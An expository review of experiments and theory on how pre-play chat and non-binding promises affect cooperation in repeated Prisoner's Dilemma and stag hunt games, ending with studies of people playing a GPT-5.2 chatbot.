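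A level-1 speaker thinks her listener ignores her, so she gains nothing by lying. If she prefers the truth in that case, her message is honest as well. No speaker in the chain makes a false promise, because only those who expect to be believed could gain from deception, and they would rather cooperate. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, the chain of reasoning fails at the first step, because a level-1 listener who believes the promise gets 100 points by defecting and only 90 by cooperating.

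This answer to Aumann requires that everyone's reasoning start from a naive speaker who tells the truth, and that players slightly prefer honesty. Even under these assumptions, Ellingsen and Östling found that in symmetric games with two players and two actions, messages from one player never reduce coordination on an equilibrium but sometimes lower average payoffs. Messages from both players raise payoffs further in some games and lower them in others.

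Rabin (1994), in *A Model of Pre-Game Communication*, starts from negotiation instead. His players talk for a long time before a game. He proves that if they reach an equilibrium, each player gets at least as much as in the efficient equilibrium that player likes least. An equilibrium is efficient if no other equilibrium makes one player better off without hurting the other. He rejects the stronger claim that the players will always end up in an efficient equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin explain that the worst a player can do is give up and tell the other to choose.

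In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this guarantee is nearly worthless because there are so many efficient equilibria, and players who agree that cooperation beats defection can still bargain over who gets the larger share. In one equilibrium of the example game with S = 70, one player defects for the first two rounds while the other cooperates, and then both cooperate permanently. The exploited player expects 70 + 0.75 × 70 + 0.5625 × 360 = 325 points and the exploiter expects 377.5. This is an equilibrium because the exploited player would get only 320 by refusing to go along, and it is efficient because no feasible outcome is better for both. Rabin's floor is therefore at most 325, compared with 320 for permanent defection, and a more carefully timed schedule of exploitation lowers it to exactly 320.

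A companion paper, *Focal Points in Pre-Game Communication*, has the players negotiate only over equilibria that stand out to them, and explores how this can make the result more efficient. If the players in the example see only two equilibria, one where both play grim trigger and one where both defect, the only efficient one gives each of them 360. The same paper states the assumption behind the 1994 model, that players can reach voluntary agreements and play any Nash equilibrium they like. Aumann objects that such an agreement gives them no reason to trust each other, so Rabin is assuming the point in dispute.

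Jamison also lets players send unlimited messages, but assumes that they treat some statements about future actions as credible and adjust their beliefs accordingly. Talk then leads to an equilibrium, and to an efficient one if the players choose their messages optimally. The result differs from the standard one because these assumptions rule out babbling.

Another approach is to accept that promises leave some doubt and ask how much. Andres, whose players are still a little unsure of each other after agreeing to cooperate, takes the idea from Emiliano Catonini's 2021 work on self-enforcing agreements. Catonini's players use forward induction: they treat a surprising move as deliberate and ask what plan would make sense of it. Suppose two players have agreed on grim trigger and one defects in the first round. If the defector had expected the agreed punishment, defecting would have earned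 340 points instead of 360. The partner may therefore conclude that the defector expected something else, and the agreement holds only if punishing still makes sense after that inference. The argument works only if each player starts by presuming that the other will honour the agreement and still looks for a rational explanation when the other doesn't.

If the player still has some doubt about the promise, S matters again. A player who thinks the partner is 50% likely to play grim trigger already has reason to cooperate when S is 70, but when S is 0, an agreement gives that player reason to cooperate only if it raises this probability above 80%.

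### Testing Aumann's conjecture

Charness tested Aumann's argument at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona with one-shot games in which two players chose between A, the safe action, and B. Both got 90 if they chose B and 70 if they chose A. If they chose differently, the player who chose A got 80 and the other got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version. The last version is Aumann's game with every payoff multiplied by ten. Choosing B makes sense only if a player thinks the other will choose it with a probability of at least two thirds in the version with 50, and at least seven eighths in the version with 0.

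Participants played ten periods, changing partners at random within groups of six. In each pair, one player marked "I intend to play A" or "I intend to play B" on a piece of paper, and the other then saw it. Charness also ran a version without messages and a version in which senders chose their action before marking the message. A control group played a Prisoner's Dilemma with messages. The percentages are the share of pairs in which both players chose the efficient or cooperative action.

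| Treatment | Both chose B |
|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no message | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message then action | 86% |
| Stag hunt, action then message | 38% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, message then action | 2% |

When the message came before the action, senders announced B 95% of the time, and senders and receivers each then played B about 94% of the time. The riskiness of the version made almost no difference, with joint success between 84% and 88% in all three. These results are hard to reconcile with Aumann's claim that such messages convey nothing.

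The Prisoner's Dilemma result helps rule out the simpler explanation that people feel bound by what they have written. Senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time and kept the promise about one time in ten. So a written promise alone was usually not enough to make senders cooperate when they had a reason to break it.

Reversing the order gave Aumann more support, as Farrell had predicted. Senders who had already chosen their action still announced B 82% of the time, but only 57% of those announcements were true. Two of the six groups played B almost throughout, two quickly settled on A, and two were still mixed at the end. On the strictest statistical test, which treats each group as one observation, Charness could not distinguish this treatment from one without messages.

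Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found much more evidence for Aumann in an experiment with 160 participants at the University of Manchester. Both players in a pair announced their intentions simultaneously by computer, and each participant met a new partner in each of ten rounds. In both main games, each player got 1,000 points if both chose Red, and a player who chose Red alone got nothing. In Game I, Blue gave 800 points whatever the other player chose, so someone planning to choose Blue had no reason to mislead the other. In Game II, as in Aumann's example, Blue gave 700 points if the other player also chose Blue and 900 if the other chose Red, so a Blue player wanted the other to choose Red.

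Talk raised the share of pairs who both chose Red from 2% to 70% in Game I, but only from 5.5% to 18.5% in Game II. People announced Red about equally often in the two games, but when both players had announced it, both chose it on 137 of 148 occasions in Game I and only 32 of 130 in Game II.

Without messages, participants played the two games in much the same way, so the payoffs alone don't explain the gap. The incentive to mislead seems to matter. Still, talk significantly increased the number of Red choices even in Game II.

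Clark and colleagues also tried a third game in which a Blue player wanted the other to choose Blue, so everyone had a positive reason to be truthful. Players kept 21 of 22 agreements on Blue and 18 of 25 on Red. But fewer than half of the announcements were for Red, and players mostly used talk to settle on the safe equilibrium, in which both chose Blue and got 900 points each. It seems that the extra 100 points each would have got if both chose Red were not worth the risk of proposing it.

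The Barcelona and Manchester results for Aumann's game differ widely. Charness ran the Manchester payoffs with his own procedure, in which one player sends one written message. Both players chose the efficient action in 84% of pairs, so the payoffs don't explain the difference. He suggests that simultaneous announcements may be harder to interpret, that messages on paper may be more convincing than messages on a computer screen, or that the two groups of students may have expected different things of each other. His experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

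These experiments are most relevant to the repeated game with S = 0, where the required belief of 0.8 falls within the range that Charness tested. Cooperation should be easier to reach with S = 70, because a listener needs much less confidence to act on the promise. But a promise to hunt stag covers only one move, which both players are about to make. A player who promises grim trigger also promises to punish a defection forever, which hurts both players, and one-shot games can't test whether people believe that part.

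## How much does one conversation before play change?

A promise to follow grim trigger leaves the listener some doubt, because a player who plans to defect would make the same promise. In Andres's theory, a conversation makes listeners more confident but not certain. Andres tests the theory by giving strangers sixty seconds to chat before they play.

### From a belief to a threshold

Andres keeps the simplification behind p*, in which your partner follows grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. Rearranging the same comparison gives the values of δ at which grim trigger is the better choice for a given p:

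δ ≥ (pg + (1 − p)l) / (p + pg + (1 − p)l).

The expression pg + (1 − p)l is the expected first-round loss, in rescaled payoffs, from opening with cooperation instead of defection, where p is the probability a player assigns to the other cooperating. Andres adds an interpretation of p to existing mathematics. Certainty (p = 1) gives the equilibrium threshold, g/(1 + g), and a 50:50 belief gives the risk-dominance threshold. Andres uses the 50:50 belief for players who cannot talk. For players who have talked, p lies between one half and one, which puts their threshold between the other two. Andres stated in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), an earlier version of the work, that this range is an assumption.

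To get a specific threshold, Andres sets p at 0.9 for players who have talked. In the example game with S = 70, g and l are both 1, so the expected cost of opening with cooperation is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1 and the threshold is 1/1.9 ≈ 0.53. With S = 0, l is 8, the expected cost is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7, and the threshold is 1.7/2.6 ≈ 0.65. Other beliefs give other thresholds:

| Belief that the partner plays grim trigger | Threshold for δ, S = 70 | Threshold for δ, S = 0 |
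|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Two predictions follow, and neither depends on the choice of 0.9. Talk should increase cooperation, because the threshold falls as p rises. S should still matter after people have talked, because the two columns meet only when p is exactly 1. The second prediction distinguishes Andres's threshold from the equilibrium threshold, which ignores S.

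Taken as a yes-or-no rule, the theory makes the same prediction with or without talk for the game with S = 70 and δ = 0.75. Cooperation already passes the risk-dominance test without talk, and talk only moves the threshold from one value below 0.75 to another. Andres instead expects more cooperation the lower the threshold is. That seems reasonable, since only about half of experienced players open by cooperating in this game when they can't talk.

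### Sixty seconds of chat

Andres ran the experiment at the University of Potsdam in May 2022 with 132 students. They played the example game at δ = 0.75, some with S = 70 and some with S = 0, and only some students in each group could chat before every supergame. The version with S = 0 and no chat had 42 participants, and the other three had 30 each. Every student played five supergames and never met the same partner twice, so nobody could build a reputation through a recognisable chat style. The screen labelled the two choices A and B, and students could write anything that did not hint at who they were. They earned a euro for every 180 points, plus five euros for taking part.

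| | Cooperation in the first round, first supergame | Cooperation in the first round, fifth supergame | Cooperation in the first round, all supergames | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **S = 70, chat** | 90% | 100% | 97% | 92% |
| **S = 70, no chat** | 53% | 53% | 51% | 44% |
| **S = 0, chat** | 87% | 70% | 78% | 72% |
| **S = 0, no chat** | 36% | 19% | 22% | 15% |

Talk raised first-round cooperation by 46 percentage points when S was 70 and by 56 points when S was 0. The gap was there from the first supergame, so people did not have to learn how to use the chat. It also lasted beyond the first round, although players could not talk once the game had started. Andres estimated that talk reduced the share of players who always defected from 37% to zero when S was 70, and from 79% to 13% when S was 0.

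The comparison between the two chat versions is weaker. Andres preregistered the hypotheses that a higher S raises cooperation, with and without chat, but not the hypotheses that chat raises beliefs and cooperation, so the large, clear effects were not preregistered. Among people who could talk, the preregistered effect of S was absent in the first supergame (90% against 87%). By the fifth supergame, first-round cooperation differed by 30 points (one-sided p = 0.03), but cooperation across all rounds was 89% against 67% (p = 0.19). Students met partners only from their own group of six, so each chat version had five independent groups, and the experiment could reliably detect only large differences.

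I'd still expect S to matter after talk, since the difference goes the right way in every supergame.

### Do people's beliefs fit the theory?

Andres also asked participants how likely they thought it was that their partner would cooperate. They answered on a slider in the first and last supergames, just after choosing their own first move and before seeing their partner's. Andres didn't pay for accurate answers, because paying for them can change how people play afterwards. The averages are easiest to read beside p*, the belief above which grim trigger is the better reply:

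| | p* | Mean belief, first supergame | Mean belief, last supergame |
|---|---|---|---|
| **S = 70, chat** | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| **S = 70, no chat** | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| **S = 0, chat** | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| **S = 0, no chat** | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

Chat raised beliefs a great deal in both versions, but not to certainty. Both findings agree with the theory. Even without payment, average beliefs were close to partners' actual behavior. With S = 0 and chat, for example, people gave their partners an 85% chance of cooperating in the first supergame, and 87% cooperated. The biggest error came in the last supergame with S = 70 and chat, when the average belief was 82% but everybody cooperated.

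But people answered after choosing their own move, so some may have adjusted their answers to justify it. The question also doesn't quite measure the belief that matters in the theory. A player who expects the partner to cooperate whatever happens should defect in every round and collect 100 points each time. The belief that the partner will cooperate and will also punish a defection makes cooperation worthwhile. Andres didn't ask people which strategies they expected others to follow over the whole supergame. The economists David Gill and Yaroslav Rosokha did ask this, in games without talk, and found that those beliefs strongly predict cooperation.

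Andres chose the value of 0.9 because the median belief among people who could chat, taken from these same answers, was close to it. The thresholds of 0.53 and 0.65 therefore describe this experiment and are not a forecast that it could have contradicted. This doesn't affect Andres's own comparisons, which change either S or the chance to talk and hold for any p between one half and one.

The value chosen for p affects any ranking of games that differ in both chat and S. With p at 0.9, δ exceeds the threshold by 0.10 in the game with chat and S = 0, and by 0.08 in the game without chat and S = 70. This order matches first-round cooperation, which was 78% with chat and 51% without, though the two margins are almost equal. With p at 0.85, the median belief with chat and S = 0 by the last supergame, the margin in that game falls to 0.04 and the order is wrong.

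The decline in beliefs when S is 0 is a problem for a theory that treats p as fixed. In that game, a cooperator needs to be 80% sure that the partner will cooperate. With chat, first-round cooperation was 87%, 83%, 73%, 77% and 70% across the five supergames. From the third supergame on, a player who knew nothing about the partner except these rates would have done better by always defecting. Five supergames are too few to show whether cooperation would have kept falling.

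People also learn something about their partner from the conversation, which might help sustain its effect. In the last supergame with S = 0, pairs whose chat was only about cooperating had an average belief of 0.95 and cooperated in every round, while pairs who also discussed defection and risk had an average belief of 0.59 and cooperated 56% of the time. So talk may help people tell which partners are likely to cooperate, rather than give everyone the same p.

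### Four players, and a game on the edge

The example game has δ well above the equilibrium threshold of 0.5. In a 2025 study in the *Journal of the European Economic Association*, Boczoń and colleagues had groups of four play a game like that and another with δ exactly on the threshold, and tested the effect of talk in both. Each player earned $20 in a round if all four cooperated and $11 if all four defected. A player who defected while the other three cooperated got $29, and a player who cooperated while anyone else defected got $2. Rescaled, these payoffs give g and l both equal to 1.

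Participants played ten supergames without talking. Before each of the next ten, the four members of a group could chat freely. At δ = 3/4, chat raised first-round cooperation from 3.5% to 98.8%. Cooperation in later rounds was 80.6%, which is high but lower than if everyone had followed grim trigger. When 98.8% of people open by cooperating, about 95% of four-person groups get through the first round without a defection, so some people must have defected later.

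Boczoń and colleagues conclude that their measure of strategic uncertainty, p*, is useful only where people cannot talk. But Andres's version of the theory suggests that the calculation still works with a different belief about the other players. If you are 90% sure of each of the other three, independently, the chance that all of them follow grim trigger is 0.73, and cooperating is worthwhile if that chance is above one third. A group chat might raise the chance of cooperation further, since people who agree in front of each other probably don't decide independently.

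The sessions at δ = 1/2 had the same payoffs and the same chat. At this δ, a player who is certain that the other three will follow grim trigger gains $9 by defecting now and loses an expected $9 later, since play lasts one more round on average. Cooperation is still an equilibrium, but the slightest doubt about the others makes defection better. Chat raised first-round cooperation only to 30.0%, and cooperation in later rounds was 4.4%. All four members of a group cooperated in almost none of those later rounds.

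This is good evidence for the belief-shift account. If talk made people certain, or just nicer, it should have worked at δ = 1/2 as well, but if it leaves a little doubt, it should fail there, because Andres's threshold is above one half for every p below one. Andres cites the result as support. However, Boczoń and colleagues tested chat at only two values of δ, so we can't tell from their experiment how far above one half δ must be for talk to work.

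### Why would talk raise confidence at all?

Andres's theory takes as given that people are more confident after talking, and doesn't explain why. Boczoń and colleagues say their design can't explain it either. They suggest that messages may show that the other person is reasonable and understands the game, or may just reduce the social distance between strangers and make trust easier.

*A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation*, by Melis Kartal and Wieland Müller, offers a fuller explanation that derives p instead of assuming it. Each player has a private taste for mutual cooperation, which is strong in some people and weak or negative in others, and cooperates if that taste is above a certain cutoff. The probability of meeting a cooperator is then the share of people above the cutoff. In equilibrium, a player exactly at the cutoff who knows this share is indifferent between the strategies.

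Their experiment used T = 50, R = 32, P = 25 and S = 12, with δ = 0.5. Cooperation can be an equilibrium only if δ is at least (50 − 32)/(50 − 25) = 0.72, so people who care only about money should always defect. Even against a partner certain to follow grim trigger, you expect 64 points from cooperating and 75 from defecting. Suppose, as a simple case of the theory, that each round of mutual cooperation is worth some extra points to you. With two rounds on average, you need 5.5 extra points a round to make up the difference if you are certain your partner will follow grim trigger. If you think the chance is 50%, you need 12, because you may also lose 13 points to a defector. At 20% you need about 32, as much as a round of mutual cooperation pays.

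Doubt therefore stops many people from cooperating who would do so if they knew their partner was willing. Talk can tell them this if enough people are truthful. Kartal and Müller assume that people who want to cooperate say so and then cooperate if their partner agrees, and that at least some of those who intend to defect say so or stay silent. They cite many experiments in which most messages were true. If everyone were honest, there would be no doubt, and any two people with a taste for cooperation worth 5.5 points would cooperate with each other.

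Talk should therefore increase the number of pairs in which both players cooperate, but not necessarily the number of individuals who cooperate. Some people who would have cooperated with a silent stranger will defect once the stranger admits planning to defect.

Kartal and Müller ran three versions of the game with 280 participants at the University of Vienna. In the first, partners moved simultaneously and could not talk. In the second, one partner moved first and the other saw the move before responding. In the third, partners moved simultaneously but could chat freely before every round. Participants played up to 60 supergames, so they had far more practice than Andres's students.

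| | First-round cooperation | Pairs in which both cooperated in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| **Simultaneous moves, no chat** | 17% | 4% |
| **One player moves first, no chat** | 31% of first movers, 62% of second movers who saw cooperation | 19% |
| **Simultaneous moves, chat** | 79% | 70% |

Chat had about as large an effect as in Potsdam, even though cooperation in this game is not an equilibrium for people who care only about money. With chat, first-round cooperation was 74% in the first supergame and did not decline with experience.

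The version in which one player moves first allows a sharper test. Among second movers who had just seen their partner cooperate, 62% cooperated in return. In the basic theory, the same people would cooperate after an honest conversation, because both situations remove the doubt about what the partner will do in the first round. If 62% of people are willing to cooperate once that doubt is gone, both members will be willing in about 39% of pairs (0.62 × 0.62). After a conversation, both players actually cooperated in 70% of pairs, which would require about 84% of people to be willing.

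Removing doubt seems to explain only part of what chat did. Kartal and Müller allow that a friendly proposal may also make the listener more willing to cooperate, and that this may work better in a chat than when the proposal is just a move shown on a screen. That would explain the rest of chat's effect, but it is an addition to the theory, and the experiment wasn't designed to measure it. These results and the model come from the July 2018 version of the paper. By October 2022, Kartal and Müller had extended the theory to cover preferences for defection as well as cooperation, and reported that it fitted both their own findings and those of many other experiments.

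The Vienna result is hard to reconcile with the failure of talk at δ = 1/2 in the groups of four. By the usual measures, the Vienna game was less favorable to cooperation. Its g was about 2.6 and its l about 1.9, compared with 1 and 1 in the groups of four, and its δ was below the equilibrium threshold instead of on it. Group size explains some of the difference, because a larger group is more likely to include someone unwilling to cooperate. But if 84% of people are willing, about half of all groups of four should consist entirely of willing people, and hardly any groups cooperated beyond the first round.

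The Vienna pairs could also talk before every round, while the groups of four could talk only before the first. In Kartal and Müller's theory this shouldn't matter much, although they chose repeated chat because they thought it would help sustain goodwill. The two laboratories also had different participants and paid them differently. A two-player game on the threshold, with a single chat, would help separate these explanations. For now, the claim that talk fails where cooperation is barely an equilibrium rests on one treatment with groups of four, and the Vienna experiment is a reason not to extend it to pairs who can keep talking.

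### A partner who cooperates anyway

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) tests the belief-shift account by using a partner whose behaviour hardly varies. In the experiment, 234 people played seven supergames each, most of them with an AI chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The payoffs were T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0, with δ = 0.80. The equilibrium threshold for this game is 0.35, the risk-dominance threshold is about 0.65, and p* is 0.27, so the game favours cooperation rather more than the example game does.

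People who could not talk to the AI cooperated in 49% of rounds. With one free-form chat before each supergame, they cooperated in 84%. Chat before every round raised this only to 85%. In a similar experiment between humans, Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler found that one chat raised cooperation by 53 points and that further chats also helped. But Anwar and Georgalos note that a 2010 meta-analysis of communication experiments by Balliet found no statistically distinguishable difference between talking only beforehand and talking throughout. They suggest that extra conversations helped little with the AI because it so rarely broke an agreement that there was nothing to repair.

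The AI cooperated in the first round of at least nine supergames out of ten, whether or not people could talk to it, and it almost never defected first. Talk therefore changed how the humans played but had little effect on how the AI played. On the belief-shift account, people expected too little cooperation from the AI, and talking to it corrected that belief.

But then experience should have corrected them too. Someone who has played several supergames against a partner that keeps opening with cooperation has good reason to put p well above 0.27. Yet the effect of chat did not fade over the seven supergames. Perhaps people without chat thought they could easily exploit the AI and underestimated how it would respond to a defection, in which case the belief that mattered was about punishment. Or perhaps chat works mostly through something other than beliefs about the partner. Participants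 almost always kept the commitments to cooperate they made to the AI, even though breaking one carried no penalty beyond the usual consequences of defecting.

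## Which messages work, and why are they believed?

There are two main explanations for why people keep non-binding promises. The coordination explanation is that talk works because cooperation is already an equilibrium, and players only need to expect it of each other. The preference explanation is that people dislike lying or breaking their word, so making a promise changes what they want to do.

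The explanations differ most about games in which cooperation is not an equilibrium, such as a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. Talk can't get selfish players to cooperate there, but a player who dislikes breaking promises may keep a promise to cooperate.

### What a dislike of lying does to the payoffs

Suppose you have promised to cooperate in a single round of the example game, and breaking the promise would bother you as much as losing c points. If your partner cooperates, you get 90 for keeping the promise and 100 − c for breaking it. If your partner defects, you get S for keeping it and 80 − c for breaking it.

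With S = 70 and c above 10, cooperation is your better move whatever your partner does. With S = 0 and c between 10 and 80, cooperation is better only if your partner also cooperates, so the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a stag hunt. In that game, if c is 30, cooperation is better only if you think your partner will cooperate with a probability above 5/7, or about 71%.

In the repeated game with δ = 0.75, a defector who falsely promises to play grim trigger gains 20 points if the partner believes it, so a player who would give up more than 20 points to avoid lying will not make that false promise.

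Suppose that half of all players plan to follow grim trigger and half plan to defect, and that everyone promises to cooperate except the would-be defectors who dislike lying too much to make that promise. If no would-be defectors dislike lying that much, half of the promises are sincere. If three quarters of them do, four fifths of the promises are sincere, just enough for a listener to cooperate when S is 0. So both explanations can be true at once in the repeated game, since some people's honesty makes it reasonable for others to believe a promise.

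### Talk in games with no cooperative equilibrium

A social dilemma is a game with the same conflict as the Prisoner's Dilemma, but with any number of players. In 1995, David Sally combined the results of 35 years of social dilemma experiments and found that people cooperated significantly more when they could communicate. Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis had similar results. Other experiments suggest that talking face to face helps more than typing.

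These findings are hard to reconcile with Charness's single Prisoner's Dilemma, in which senders marked a prepared sentence and mostly broke their promises. The form of the message may explain some of the difference. In *Leading by Words*, Koukoumelis, Levati and Weisser (2009) let people write anything except threats, offers of payment and clues to their identity. Each member of a group of four received 25 tokens and could keep them or put them into a common pot. A token in the pot earned 0.4 for every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the group as a whole gained 0.6. Each member ended with 25 if everyone kept their tokens and 40 if everyone contributed them all.

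In some groups, one randomly chosen member could send the others a message before they decided. This raised contributions substantially, even in groups that played only once, where contributing couldn't affect later rounds. In groups that played ten times, a single message at the start had a lasting effect. The other three members couldn't reply, so they hadn't promised anything, and the preference explanation needs more than a dislike of breaking promises to account for their contributions. Koukoumelis and colleagues suggest that the message may remind people of a norm of cooperation they already accept, or point out how much everyone would gain.

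A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round also has no cooperative equilibrium for players who care only about money. In Kagel's *Cooperation through communication* (2018), opponents in such a game could talk freely, and between 95% and 100% of them cooperated in the first round, whether they played as individuals or in two-person teams.

First-round cooperation is weak evidence for the preference explanation, though. In 1982, the economist David Kreps and colleagues showed that a selfish player who thinks the partner might be a conditional cooperator has reason to cooperate early in such a game and defect near the end. Talk could make this more likely just by making the partner seem more cooperative. Last-round behavior would be a better test, because a selfish player has nothing left to gain from cooperating.

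The one-shot result of Koukoumelis and colleagues avoids this problem. Kartal and Müller's Vienna experiment also avoids it to a degree, because chat greatly increased cooperation even though δ was too low for selfish players to sustain it. Coordination alone can't explain either result.

### Guilt or keeping one's word

Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg proposed in 2006 that people might keep a promise because they would feel guilty about letting the listener down. The speaker knows that the promise has raised the listener's expectations, so breaking it would cause guilt. Alternatively, people might want to keep their word whatever the listener expects.

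These theories make different predictions in the repeated game. If a player promises grim trigger and then always defects, a partner who believed the promise gets 50 points less than expected when S is 70 and 120 less when S is 0. If guilt grows with the partner's disappointment, people should be more reluctant to lie when S is 0, while a plain wish to keep one's word should be equally strong in both versions. In Andres's experiment, more players always defected after a chat when S was 0, the opposite of what the guilt theory predicts. But a lower S also makes it riskier to trust a partner, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of guilt.

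Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, separated guilt about disappointing others from the wish to keep one's word by switching partners. After people had exchanged messages, the experimenter gave some of them new partners and told only the person who was about to decide. That person might now face someone who had received a promise from somebody else and whose hopes were just as high. Guilt should lead people to honour that promise too, but a wish to keep their own word should not. Vanberg found that changes in what others expected to earn could not account for the effect of promises, and concluded that people value keeping a promise for its own sake.

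Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2020) argue that an earlier test of these two theories studied informal agreements, in which both sides commit themselves, rather than one-sided promises. If so, the earlier evidence may be more relevant to the repeated game, since two people who chat before playing usually reach a joint agreement. People may also have several motives for keeping promises. Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019), in *Promises, expectations, and social cooperation*, identify three, including a sense of duty that people feel whether or not the other person expects them to keep the promise.

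### Menus and free chat

Many experimenters let participants choose only from a short list of messages, because such messages are easier to analyse. In *Communication and Cooperation* (2016), Cooper and Kühn tested whether this restriction changes the effect of talk. Paired participants set a low, medium or high price in each of two periods. The second period represented the rest of an infinitely repeated game with δ = 2/3.

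Two players who choose high prices in both periods get 60 and then 120 points, for a total of 180. A player who undercuts with a medium price in the first period gets 114. What happens next decides whether this pays:

| Response in the second period | Undercutter's total |
|---|---|
| **Both choose high prices anyway** | 234 |
| **Both switch to medium prices** | 204 |
| **Both switch to low prices** | 144 |

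Only the switch to low prices makes undercutting unprofitable, so an agreement to charge high prices is credible only if it includes that threat.

Participants first played ten rounds without communicating, changing partners each time. By the tenth round, 85% were choosing the low price in the first period. They could then communicate for ten more rounds. Nearly everyone who had free chat cooperated from then on. Among those who chose messages from a menu, cooperation jumped and then faded, even when the menu let them suggest what should happen if someone cheated.

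Cooper and Kühn suspected that the menu failed because players had to send their messages at the same time and so couldn't settle on a plan. They let some pairs take turns, with one or two rounds of messages. These pairs reached many more agreements but cooperated no more often. When two players had agreed on high prices, a player kept to the agreement 44% of the time if neither had proposed changing the second-period price in response to cheating, 70% if one had, and 93% if both had. But only 17 pairs in 1,140 games agreed on a plan with such a response. Almost all the other full agreements were to charge high prices in the second period whatever happened in the first, which makes cheating profitable.

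People who propose a punishment may also understand the game better or be more determined to cooperate, so part of the rise from 44% to 93% probably reflects who sent the message. Still, participants often punished cheats without having warned them, even though warnings were free to send. Among pairs who had agreed on high prices throughout, 82% of players chose the high price in the second period if their partner had kept the agreement, compared with 45% if their partner had chosen the low price.

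Cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma may not require explicit threats. Kagel's participants hardly talked about punishment and mostly discussed how much more they could earn by cooperating. If they came into conflict early, they usually had to compensate the injured side before they could cooperate again. Threats may matter more in Cooper and Kühn's game because charging the high price, which earns 120, is an attractive alternative to punishing a cheater. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the obvious response to a defection is to defect, so players may not need to say that they will.

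### What players without a channel want to say

Cooper and Kagel (2023), in *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, recorded what players think about when they can't talk to their opponents. Fifty-eight teams of two played with T = 175, R = 105, P = 75, S = 5 and δ = 0.90, and teammates could chat only with each other. The basin of attraction of always defect was 0.26, so the game favoured cooperation.

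Most teams nevertheless began by planning to defect in every round, mainly because they feared that the other team would defect. More than half of these teams later changed to a cooperative plan, usually grim trigger or a more lenient version of it. They talked about "leading by example", which meant cooperating for a few rounds and hoping that the other team followed. To send this message, a team gave up 70 points each time it cooperated with a defector, and it needed more than two rounds of mutual cooperation to earn them back. One team member wrote, "if we could just send them like one sentence we'd have it made".

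The teams' plans were also much vaguer than the strategies in game theory. They covered the first few rounds, and teammates improvised when something unexpected happened. Someone with such a plan can sincerely promise to start by cooperating but has no full strategy to announce. This could be why people rarely mention punishment even when they can write anything.

### A pledge that exposes cooperators

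If listeners doubt promises because nothing holds speakers to them, making promises binding should help. Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2011), in *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas*, tested this with 180 people at Purdue University. Participants played in groups of four and were randomly paired within their group each round. They saw how many people had cooperated but not who, so nobody could build a reputation. Two cooperators each got 25 points, and two defectors each got 10. A lone defector got 30 and a lone cooperator 5. δ was 0.95, far above the 0.25 needed for cooperation to be an equilibrium.

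Some groups could announce "cooperate", "defect" or "not sure" to everybody, under neutral labels. In one version they could do this before every round, and in another they had four tries at a message before every fourth round. In the pledge version, people announced their intentions every four rounds, and anyone could pay one point to audit a round. Each person whose move in the audited round contradicted their last announcement lost ten points, but "not sure" carried no penalty. In the last version, people could chat freely for two minutes every four rounds.

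| | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation right after announcing it |
|---|---|---|
| **No talk** | 70.5% | – |
| **Message every round** | 78.0% | 64.1% |
| **Four tries at a message** | 76.5% | 75.2% |
| **Pledge with audits** | 65.0% | 88.7% |
| **Free chat** | 100% | – |

Cooperation over the whole game was more than 30 percentage points higher with free chat than in any other version, although the chat result comes from a single session with 20 people. Announcements chosen from the menu did not raise cooperation significantly. They were informative, since people who announced cooperation did cooperate more, but many people exploited this. With a message every round, 42% of those who had the chance defected after announcing cooperation and seeing the other three do the same.

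Pledges nearly eliminated lying, but they left honest people open to exploitation. If someone requests an audit, a person who has pledged to cooperate earns 25 by cooperating with a cooperator and 20 by defecting. Against a defector, the pledger earns 5 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. An audited pledger therefore earns more by cooperating, even with someone who is exploiting them. A person who announced "not sure" can defect on a pledger and still earn 29 after paying for the audit that keeps the pledger cooperating. Defectors who had announced "not sure" made 46% of all audit requests. People soon saw the danger, and 63% of announcements in the pledge version were "not sure", compared with 34% when messages were free and frequent.

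A pledge to cooperate for four rounds also removes the threat of retaliation that supports cooperation in the repeated game, because pledgers who retaliate must pay the penalty. A pledge to cooperate as long as everyone else does might have worked better, but the menu didn't include one.

The evidence that pledges reduced cooperation is mixed. In a regression on individual choices, which gives longer games more weight, Camera and colleagues found significantly less cooperation with pledges than without talk. When they compared group averages, they found no difference in cooperation (p = 0.98) and only weak evidence that all four members cooperated together less often (p = 0.08). In the published article, *Binding promises and cooperation among strangers* (2013), they claim only that binding promises did not increase cooperation. That is still a poor result, because the promises made announcements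 much more truthful.

### Promises to a chatbot

People who talk to an AI may not trust its words as they would a person's. Anwar and Georgalos reached that conclusion in the March 2026 version of their study. They compared 126 people who had played with the GPT-5.2 chatbot, chatting either before every round or only before the first, with 108 people who had played each other in Dvorak and Fehrler's earlier experiment. They reported four findings:

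- Cooperation with the AI was high from the start but levelled off at about 82%. Between humans it reached 94% with one chat and 99% with chat before every round in the last three supergames.
- Chatting before every round instead of once increased cooperation between humans but not with the AI.
- After a single chat, people playing the AI mostly followed grim trigger, while experienced human pairs mostly followed tit for tat. With chat before every round, most experienced people playing other humans cooperated unconditionally, and people playing the AI had no dominant strategy.
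- People made more explicit commitments to the AI and sent it fewer emotional and social messages.

Anwar and Georgalos inferred that people cooperated with the AI but protected themselves by being ready to punish it.

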